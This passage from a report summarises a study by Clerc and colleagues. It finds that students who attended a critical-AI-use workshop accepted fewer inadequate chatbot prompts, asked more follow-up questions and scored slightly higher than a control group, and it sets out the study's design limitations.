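Two days later, 76 of these students and 40 who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information. Workshop students accepted 51.5% of these inadequate prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final answers scored an average of 11.38 out of 20, against 10.29 for the control group.

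The workshop students also seem to have avoided the indiscriminate distrust that Puppart and Aru found. They accepted good prompts nearly as often as the control group did. Rejecting a prompt is only useful to a student who can write a better one, and control students' answers scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted it. Workshop students' answers showed no such drop.

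Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to groups by school timetable, so the workshop students may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers analysed judgements of the chatbot's answers only where students had accepted the suggested prompt. Workshop students rejected more of the inadequate prompts, so the two groups were judging slightly different sets of answers.

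Students also filled in questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and their awareness of their own thinking. The scores were almost unrelated to their final marks (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). The workshop hardly changed the students' self-reported views of AI, even though they later used the chatbot differently. A school that evaluated the workshop with a feedback form would probably have concluded that it had little effect.
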